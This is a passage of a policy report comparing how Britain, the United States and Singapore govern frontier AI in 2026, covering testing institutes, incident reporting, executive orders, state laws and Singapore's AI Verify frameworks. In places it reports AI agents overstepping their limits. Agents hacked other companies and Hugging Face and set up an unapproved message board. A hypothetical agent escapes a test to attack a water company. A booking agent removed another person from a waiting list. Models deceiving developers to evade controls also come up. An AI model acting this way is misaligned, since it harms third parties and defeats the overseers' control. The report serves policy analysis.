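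De Zoete and Burnikell connect this to developers' use of AI to build their next models. AISI sees evidence that this use is speeding developers up. Faisal reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. This figure is a poor measure of how much the agents discovered, but it shows that OpenAI relies on them heavily. Using AI to build AI could eventually lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement.

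In the passages that Burnham read to MPs, AISI called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go. It believed, again with high uncertainty, that capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. This judgement comes from experts who see unreleased models, but it includes no probability or date, so ministers cannot use it to set a numerical risk limit. It can still help them decide where a law should apply, because systems that help to build other systems do so inside the company, before any release.

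The letter also raises a problem for the committee's fifth gap. If no method ensures that a model behaves as intended, a law requiring proof of good behaviour before release would ban every frontier model. To avoid a ban, legislators would have to accept other evidence, such as tests of what the model can do, proof that its containment works and a tested plan for shutting it down.

### Four guardrails and a Manchester Compact

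Burnham announced his response on 30 November to the Commons Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other committees. He said humans must always keep control of AI and called for international agreement on four "guardrails" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

- Control: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Transparency: developers share what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly.
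- Verification: independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- Public benefit: AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on the guardrails. AISI is to publish draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States will hand over the presidency. Burnham also offered other countries AISI's expertise.

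The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told Burnham that the guardrails echoed the committee's report. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister added that independent experts could work inside AI companies. That would go well beyond AISI's current arrangement, because an expert on the premises could observe training and internal use as well as a finished model.

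The guardrails are much less specific than the ten gaps. They do not mention compensation, whistleblowers or a government power to stop a release, and "step in" could mean that the developer intervenes or that the state does. The fourth guardrail is hard to reconcile with open-weight models, which bad actors can download as easily as anyone else. Governments that want to encourage open models might agree to it but disagree about what it requires.

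At home, Burnham set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. An AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance already reports to him. The Budget put £500 million into frontier AI testing, cyber defences that use AI, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The announcement gave no breakdown of the money, so AISI's share could be small.

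Burnham cited a late-November hack of the DWP. He said its speed and nature suggested that the hackers used AI tools, although the investigation was continuing. He also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, but such a large jump in one month is hard to explain by reporting habits alone.

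### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the closest to becoming law. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Organisations covered by the bill would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face higher fines for neglecting security. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that technology providers could also have to warn their customers. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was still before Parliament at the end of the month.

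In a hypothetical case, a developer's agent escapes from a test and breaks into a water company's control system. The water company must report the attack within 24 hours, perhaps without knowing who or what attacked it. The developer could use the agent's logs to explain what happened, but the basic reporting duty does not apply to the developer. Narayan's interest in near misses matters because if the developer catches the agent just before it reaches the water company, there is no attack to report, even though containment failed in the same way.

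The bill does not yet cover organisations like the one Burnham used as his example. The government plans to add only a commitment to review whether the new rules should apply to government services such as the DWP's. Separately, officials used frontier AI in two pilots to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of government code, and Narayan has extended the programme.

Ministers added two sets of powers during the bill's passage. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes amendments from August that would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier, or to restrict or remove its products. Ministers would not have to name the supplier in public or send it a copy of the order. The powers adapt those that Britain used against Huawei equipment in its 5G networks. If ministers applied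 them to an AI model, they could halt its use by an electricity grid or a hospital, but the public version would stay on sale. The secrecy may protect national security, but would make it hard for a supplier to challenge a mistake.

The second set came in October, in the clause that Smith reads as a power over AI companies anywhere in the world. On her reading, a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre uses its model. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment more modestly, as a way for the government to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers plan to settle the details through secondary legislation and consultation.

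Both accounts may be accurate, because a broad power can have a modest stated purpose. If the broad reading is correct, the clause would partly fill the gaps on model access and incident reporting, but only for models linked to an essential service. Smith objects that ministers introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament about a day to examine it. Her objection has merit because the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had only just begun taking evidence on what such powers should contain.

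### Copyright as a ban on superintelligence

Before these announcements, Narayan had given a different reason for not writing a frontier AI law. At the Labour conference in the autumn, he said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass humans and might escape their control. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his arguments that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law makes it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" of the usual kind. He would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

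Breese reports that John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told the website Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the position. Developers may train on material they own or have licensed. If they copy other material without permission, the owners can sue, but the developers are unlikely to have committed a crime. Buyers thought the minister meant that getting the rights to enough text would be very difficult and expensive, a commercial obstacle that a rich company could overcome.

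Whether copying breaks copyright law also depends on where it happens. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing, another law firm, pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the developer of an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence the training took place in the UK. So a developer can train a model abroad and offer it to British users without breaking British copyright law on training.

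Even a copyright ban with no loopholes would do little for safety, because none of the ten gaps concerns who owns the training data. The ban would permit a dangerous model trained entirely on licensed books and forbid a harmless one trained on a library of pirated novels.

### Whether to wait for an international agreement

The government has a practical reason for wanting international principles first. Companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights. A British order to stop training would have no force in California or Hangzhou, and a British ban on an open model would not remove it from computers in other countries, where attackers could still use it against British targets. An agreement that included the American and Chinese governments could address these problems in the countries where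 the models are developed.

Britain also needs foreign models for its own cyber defence. Smith points out that researchers used OpenAI's tools to find a recent flaw in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. If a strict law led companies to launch later in Britain, its defenders would wait for tools that attackers elsewhere already had. AISI's loss of access in September showed how quickly Britain can lose early sight of American models.

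The size of that risk is uncertain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the European Union, which has a general AI law while Britain does not. If that law explained the whole difference, it would affect about one release in 25. The figures are not evidence that companies would abandon a country for passing such a law, though the affected release might be the model that defenders most needed.

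British law can also reach developers based abroad. An American company that sells medical devices in Britain must meet British safety requirements, and a foreign carmaker will need British authorisation for a self-driving car. Parliament could similarly make incident reports or outside testing a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. This approach is weakest for open-weight models and systems that a developer uses only internally, because nobody sells them.

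Waiting for a G20 agreement could delay legal duties on developers for years. G20 members usually reach agreements by consensus, and their declarations are not legally binding. Even if they agreed the Manchester Compact, countries would still need national laws to impose duties on companies. If G20 leaders agreed the compact in late 2027, Parliament took a year to pass a law, and the law took as long as the Automated Vehicles Act to come into full operation, developers would first have to comply in about 2032. By comparison, open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. A simple reporting duty could start much sooner, but only if ministers prepared it before the negotiations ended.

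Until then, Britain would depend on companies' promises. A company that slows down voluntarily may lose customers to one that does not, and companies have reason to keep embarrassing findings private. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the leading companies, including Anthropic, had told him intervention was needed. Some of them may welcome a law because it would also bind their competitors.

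Seeking an international agreement before legislating makes most sense for the gaps that Britain cannot close alone, chiefly internal deployment abroad and the release of open weights. The lack of an agreement is a poor reason to delay closing the others. Parliament could protect British whistleblowers, clarify liability for harm in Britain and require incident reports from any company that sells frontier models in the country, without waiting for the United States or China. A working reporting system would also strengthen Britain's position in negotiations with other governments.

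Even under these narrower laws, developers might become more guarded with AISI if their answers could lead to a fine. They talk to it openly now partly because it cannot punish them. Parliament dealt with a similar problem in the Automated Vehicles Act by separating the inspectors who investigate crashes from the officials who can penalise companies. A frontier AI law could likewise leave AISI to investigate and give another body the power to fine or halt developers.

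## The United States approach

Most of the developers that a British frontier AI law would cover are American, and their own country has no general AI statute either. The American approach is usually called "market-led", meaning that developers decide when to release a model, technical standards are voluntary, and the law acts mainly after someone has been harmed. This described federal policy well until the spring of 2026, but the White House has since helped decide which customers may use some new models. Three states have also passed laws that put duties on frontier developers, and California's was already in force by that spring.

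### Voluntary standards and deregulation

An American company needs no licence to launch a chatbot. Older laws still apply to particular uses, as they do in Britain. For example, the Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices before sale, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives its customers. According to MeriTalk, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, favours regulating AI sector by sector. The British white paper proposed a similar approach.

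The main general federal guide to AI risk is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that buys software to rank emergency patients would name someone responsible for it (govern), work out whom a wrong ranking could hurt (map), test how often the software ranks urgent cases too low (measure), and then fix, restrict or drop it (manage). NIST does not set a passing score or inspect organizations for compliance. The framework can still matter because a customer can require its use in a contract and a lawyer can cite it as evidence of what a careful company does.

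President Donald Trump took office in January 2025 promising to remove barriers to AI. On his first day he revoked an order by Joe Biden that had required AI companies to share safety test results with the government (CGTN, 2026). His administration then turned to the states, which were writing their own AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, which lawyers call pre-emption, and a court can strike one down.

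The administration and its allies have tried to block state AI laws through both Congress and the courts. In June 2025 a Senate committee tried to withhold broadband money from states that did not comply with a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The full Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the department has since joined a lawsuit by the developer xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

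### Speed, China and the courts

Trump's AI adviser David Sacks has called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America". Supporters of this view think the United States leads in AI because companies could build and sell without asking permission, and that the country needs this lead for its security and its economy. PBS reported that in May 2026 Trump refused to sign a draft order on reviewing new models, and said he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China.

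AISI estimated that the best open-weight models, several of them Chinese, trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If that is right, holding back an American model for 30 days would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. If only American developers had to wait, equally dangerous models would still arrive from elsewhere, and American defenders would have had less time with the best tools.

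The argument also relies on the courts. An official who writes rules in advance must guess how a product will fail, while a judge and jury can examine a real injury and what the company knew beforehand. Fear of large damages also gives companies a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. American courts suit this approach because lawyers often take injury cases for a share of the winnings, claimants who lose don't usually pay the other side's costs, and juries can award extra damages to punish bad conduct. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide and argue, without needing an AI statute, that the app was a defective product.

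Lawsuits deter companies best when the harm is limited and easy to trace. If a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion a year. But the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $100 million a year, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Under Britain's ALARP test, an employer might have to spend several times the full $1 billion. The argument for relying on lawsuits is therefore strong for faulty chatbots but weak for the catastrophes that frontier laws are meant to prevent.

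### How a voluntary review became an approval

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 changed the White House's position. Until then, officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026).

The government already had a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the Commerce Department and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Like AISI, it tests models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Congress did not establish CAISI by law, so a president could close or rename it.

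On 2 June Trump signed an order that gave most of the new work to security agencies instead. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out a three-step review.

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities.
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.
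3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model could help someone make a biological weapon and still fall below it. The order also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing" of new models. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes the order as the first to give the federal government a role in proactively assessing how advanced models can affect security.

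Ten days later the Commerce Department issued a binding order requiring Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a security review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

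OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch of GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it released the model to only a small group of partners on 26 June, and officials cleared a broad launch in early July. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the government also had to approve the partners in Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity programmes. In September the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI for a time.

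*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the review is voluntary in name only. The centre is a left-leaning think tank that firmly opposes the administration, but others have reached a similar view. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls the review a "soft compliance system" that a company cannot refuse once officials see a security risk, according to the Chinese business report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026).

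The evidence is clearest for Anthropic, which received a binding order. OpenAI agreed to a request, and nobody outside the government knows what would have happened if it had refused. But OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its two best models for two weeks, so "voluntary" overstates how free its choice was. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects to how officials decide, because the criteria are secret and Congress has not authorised the system. A company that suspects political favouritism would find it hard to prove.

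The administration finished the review framework in August and showed it only to companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued that such models widen competition and help defenders. But the release of an open model cannot be reversed, so checking it beforehand matters more than it does for a closed model.

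Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House that month about "chaotic" oversight. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Trump to publish the framework. There is a good reason to keep the test tasks secret, since they could help an attacker, but it does not apply to the procedure, such as how long a review lasts and how a developer can contest the result.

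### The White House Accord

By September OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had hacked other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.

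The accord is one page long, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it calls for four layers of control and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

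The first version had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

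Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Oddly, they are due a month before the standards they would presumably audit against. Each company writes its own standards, so a company with weak standards could pass a strict audit. Outside auditors may still notice problems that staff have stopped seeing, and it is easier to hold a company to a dated public promise than to a vague one. The FTC could in principle treat a broken promise as deception, but that would mean acting against companies whose pact the president had praised.

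### Three state laws

States have gone further than the federal government. After California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, legislators there and in other states moved from liability towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). This shift led to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if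 someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same revenue threshold. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives a reporting deadline of 72 hours and a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's law takes effect at the same time and has similar aims. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These auditors will have statutory backing, which the accord's auditors lack.

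The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company above the revenue threshold, and far less for the leading developers. Companies would probably worry more about bad publicity and about a violation being used as evidence in a lawsuit.

The definition of an incident is a more serious weakness. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says that the California and New York definitions mostly require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, but also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July are not known to have injured anyone. OpenAI might have had to report them only if their unapproved message board counted as deception that made a catastrophe more likely, which its lawyers could dispute. Collecting near misses, as Narayan suggests, would catch such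 cases more reliably.

### Three bills in Congress

The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, proposed duties for frontier developers and would have given CAISI a basis in statute. It could also have overridden all three state frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock considered it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it displaced so much state law. Policy Gradients reports that its successor in July, the FRONTIER Act, took precedence only over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models.

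*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were under consideration by December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Who would test models | Control over release | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary can block them | Limits on how fast capabilities grow; developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders |
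| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Every advanced model needs approval first | A full licensing system |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the ten remedies that British MPs proposed in November. It covers models that a company uses only internally, where the Hugging Face hack began, and it would let CAISI require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research done by AI systems. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem.

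None of the three is close to passing. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer and the other two have none. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that the House had not voted on any of the eleven. Bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which improves the bills' chances, but the president can veto them.

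AI companies also disagree. OpenAI wants one national standard to replace state laws. 高 reports that Anthropic supports mandatory tests and giving the government power to block risky models, but opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong.

### Compared with Britain

The table sets out the position in early December 2026 for a frontier model.

| Question | Britain | United States |
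|---|---|---|
| Who may see it before release? | AISI, if the developer agrees and Washington does not object | CAISI and security agencies, formally by agreement |
| Who may stop it? | Nobody has a specific power to stop a release | No AI statute allows it, but the Commerce Department has used export controls to the same effect |
| Who must report an incident? | Developers have no general duty to | Large developers, within 15 days in California and, from January, 72 hours in New York |
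| Who pays for harm? | Whoever a claimant can prove liable, mainly under contract or negligence law | Much the same in principle, under state law, with better odds for the claimant |

The American government is stronger than the British one on the first two questions because the developers are American companies and officials can threaten them with powers that Congress wrote for purposes other than regulating AI. Britain could not copy this by issuing a similar order, because withdrawing a model from British users would leave it on sale everywhere else. American policy is also erratic, having changed from deregulation to case-by-case approval within a few months. Developers can read California's law and plan for it, but they can read the White House's framework only if officials show it to them.

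The rules on incidents contradict the labels "market-led" for the United States and "safety-first" for Britain most clearly. A large developer in the United States must publish a safety framework and report the worst incidents, and must not punish staff who raise the alarm. Britain doesn't require a framework or incident reports, and its general whistleblowing law was not written for AI, so MPs want stronger protection. California can also enforce its rules more easily than Britain could, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there.

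Outside frontier AI, Britain has stricter rules than the United States for many uses. British employers must reduce risks before anyone is hurt, and a self-driving car in Britain will need national authorisation that American federal law does not require. Compensation is harder to compare. American victims can find a lawyer more easily and may win more, while in Britain the loser usually pays the winner's legal costs, which discourages people with uncertain claims. But British law already makes insurers pay for crashes that self-driving cars cause, so victims do not have to sue a software company first.

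British officials gain something from the state laws because they can read the safety frameworks that developers publish for California. But California keeps individual incident reports confidential and will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, so a British hospital that uses a model involved in an incident may never learn which developer had the problem.

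## The Singapore approach

Singapore has no general AI law either. Through voluntary frameworks, its government asks organisations to record how they chose, tested and explained an AI system, and it offers free tools for producing those records. Singapore also tests AI systems and has binding laws against some of the harms they can cause, so the common label "documentation-focused" describes its frameworks but not its whole approach.

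The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) does most of Singapore's work on AI safety and risk. It regulates telecoms and media and also serves as the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC). Its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, develops testing tools with companies. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) sets policy.

### What organisations are asked to record

Singapore launched its first Model AI Governance Framework at Davos in January 2019. The second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), added company examples and advice on robustness, reproducibility and audits. It is for organisations in any industry that deploy AI at scale. A company that followed the advice when using a model to shortlist job applicants would keep several records.

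- Risk: an assessment of whom the model could harm, which the company reviews periodically, and its reasons for any departure from its own stated values.
- Human role: whether a person approves each decision, supervises the model and can take over, or has no part in the decision.
- Data: where the training data came from and how staff changed it.
- Model: how staff trained and selected it, and an audit trail of the decisions it influenced.
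- Communication: what the company tells applicants about the model, and how they can ask for a review.

The company decides how much human oversight to use by rating how likely and how severe the harm from a wrong decision would be. PDPC gives the simple example of an online shop that recommends food. A bad recommendation does little harm, so nobody needs to check it. The framework does not say which level of oversight a hiring model needs, so the company decides for itself and records its reasons.

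Generative AI made some of these records harder to keep, because a company that rents a language model cannot describe training data it has never seen. The framework for generative AI, published on 30 May 2024, therefore covers developers as well as deployers. Privacy World's *Singapore publishes generative AI model governance framework* (2024) explains that the framework makes everyone along the chain of development responsible to end users. The framework suggests that developers publish a label like those on food, listing the data they used, their test results, and the model's known limits and intended uses. A deployer can then keep the label with its own records. The digital development minister, Josephine Teo, has since announced a study of "nutrition labels" for AI applications, according to Conventus Law.

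In January 2026 Singapore added a framework for AI agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. The framework asks deployers to limit an agent's risks in advance, keep humans accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. In practice, a deployer would list the tools and data the agent can reach, mark the points where a person must approve its actions, and keep test results and logs. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* adds that deployers should tell users what the agent can do, what data it can access and what users are responsible for.

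IMDA updated this framework on 20 May. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that the new version draws on feedback from more than 60 companies and includes case studies from Google, Tencent and others. The new version also covers systems of several agents, agents bought from other companies, and automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily (Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)).

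### AI Verify step by step

AI Verify, which dates from 2022, turns general advice like this into a list of checks covering 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and a broad one on inclusive growth and the well-being of society and the environment. An assessment has four steps.

1. The company describes the system and what it is for, and selects the checks that apply.
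2. It answers the process checks. The *AI Verify testing framework* gives each check an outcome to aim for, steps towards it and the evidence that would show the company took them. The company marks whether it has completed each step and adds an explanation where necessary.
3. It runs technical tests. The software feeds data to the model and studies the outputs without examining the model's inner workings. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023), the toolkit tests fairness, explainability and robustness.
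4. The software combines the answers and test results into a report, which the company can show to customers, partners or regulators.

The other eight principles therefore depend on the process checks alone. A company can ask an outsider to do the assessment or assess itself. If it assesses itself, nobody else has to look at the evidence.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* states that only an unmodified report from the toolkit counts as an AI Verify report. This rule discourages companies from deleting bad results, though they still choose the test data. AI Verify sets no ethical standards and does not guarantee that a system is safe or free from bias.

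The original toolkit was built for models that sort or predict, such as one that scores job applicants. The foundation has since extended the process checks to generative AI and offers separate tools for testing it.

### A fairness check on hiring software

A company that wants to check its shortlisting model for bias could use the American "four-fifths rule", under which the selection rate for a protected group should be at least 80 per cent of the majority group's rate. PDPC's framework describes how pymetrics, a maker of hiring software, applies the rule to its models.

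| Part of the check | What the company files |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the company test whether the model disadvantages women? |
| Process | Managers chose the four-fifths rule before testing and named someone to review the result |
| Documentary evidence | Minutes of the decision, a description of the test data and the reviewer's signed note |
| Technical test | The model shortlisted 90 of 300 men (30 per cent) and 50 of 200 women (25 per cent) |
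| Result | 25 ÷ 30 = 0.83, which is above 0.8, so the model passes |

A reader could conclude that the company took bias seriously, chose a recognised measure in advance and met its limit on this set of applicants, but not that the model treats women fairly in general. With so few applicants, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.62 to 1.12, so the true ratio could easily be below the limit.

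The result could also hide a worse problem. The next table divides the same applicants by age.

| Applicants | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 54 of 180 (30%) | 42 of 120 (35%) | 1.17 |
| 40 and over | 36 of 120 (30%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 0.33 |
| All | 90 of 300 (30%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 0.83 |

Women over 40 were a third as likely to be shortlisted as men over 40, yet every entry in the company's file is true. A separate test by age would have revealed a problem, since the model shortlisted 32 per cent of younger applicants and 22 per cent of older ones, a ratio of 0.69.

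The file is still useful because an auditor can see from it that the company tested the model only for differences by sex, and can ask for the figures by age. Without a file, the auditor would first have to find out whether anyone had tested the model at all.

### Testing whole applications

A language model may do well in its developer's tests and still fail inside a hospital's software, where it has to work with old databases and medical abbreviations. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to find out how to test such applications. They matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* reports more than 100 participants in ten industries.

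The systems included a tool that summarises medical reports, a health adviser, a bank's internal chatbot, an airport's virtual assistant and an aid for money-laundering investigators. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) argues that AI testing has mostly focused on the safety of models and needs to shift to the reliability of the complete systems built on them.

The participants had to decide which errors mattered in each setting. They often lacked suitable test data and had to create it. They learned more by testing the steps inside an application than by looking only at its final answer. Some used a second language model to mark the answers quickly, but people had to check its marking. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting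 the results.

This is good practical evidence about how to test, and the main reason that calling Singapore's approach "documentation-focused" undersells it. It is weaker evidence of how reliable AI applications usually are, because the organisations volunteered and those with something to hide had little reason to join.

The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. IMDA also used lessons from the pilot in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide to testing applications built on large language models before they go live. The guide covers five risks, including fabricated answers, leaks of confidential data and users who trick the application into misbehaving. A hospital could use it to plan tests of a note-taking application.

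Agents need different tests, because an agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes an Australian agent that was asked to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got a place would have counted this as a success. In its second starter kit, released on 14 October 2026, IMDA therefore tells testers to examine which tools an agent used, what information it opened and whether it stayed within its permissions.

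On the same day, IMDA named the first five firms accredited to test AI for other companies. Each accreditation lasts a year and covers only certain kinds of test, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). The scheme is small, and no general rule requires companies to hire one of the five. Cavanaugh and Camilleri have proposed something similar for Britain.

### Frontier models and international research

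Singapore's AI Safety Institute is based at Nanyang Technological University. In November 2024 it led a joint trial with the British and American institutes in which several countries tested the same model. The Singapore institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes this as a proof of concept for international testing. Shared methods make different institutes' results easier to compare.

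The government has also approached developers directly. It agreed with Microsoft in June 2026 to explore ways of testing frontier models, and in October it signed a memorandum with Anthropic. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised technical exchanges on evaluating its models. Such promises are much weaker than a right to test every model before release. Singapore depends on developers' goodwill as much as Britain does, and has less experience of testing their unreleased models.

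Singapore may have more influence through technical standards. It has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking generative AI and testing it with simulated attacks. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* says the proposal builds on AI Verify and the first starter kit. If other countries adopt the standard, methods that Singapore tried with volunteers could become a normal condition of contracts there.

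### Binding law

The voluntary frameworks do not replace ordinary law, and PDPC warns that following its framework does not prove compliance with any sector's rules. Several Acts already apply to AI, and most of them target a harm rather than a technology.

| Law | How it applies to AI |
|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Act | Limits how organisations collect and use personal data, including in AI systems |
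| Workplace Fairness Act (passed, but still "upcoming" in July 2026) | Requires fair hiring whether or not the employer uses AI |
| Online Criminal Harms Act | Lets the police disrupt scams, including those that use AI |
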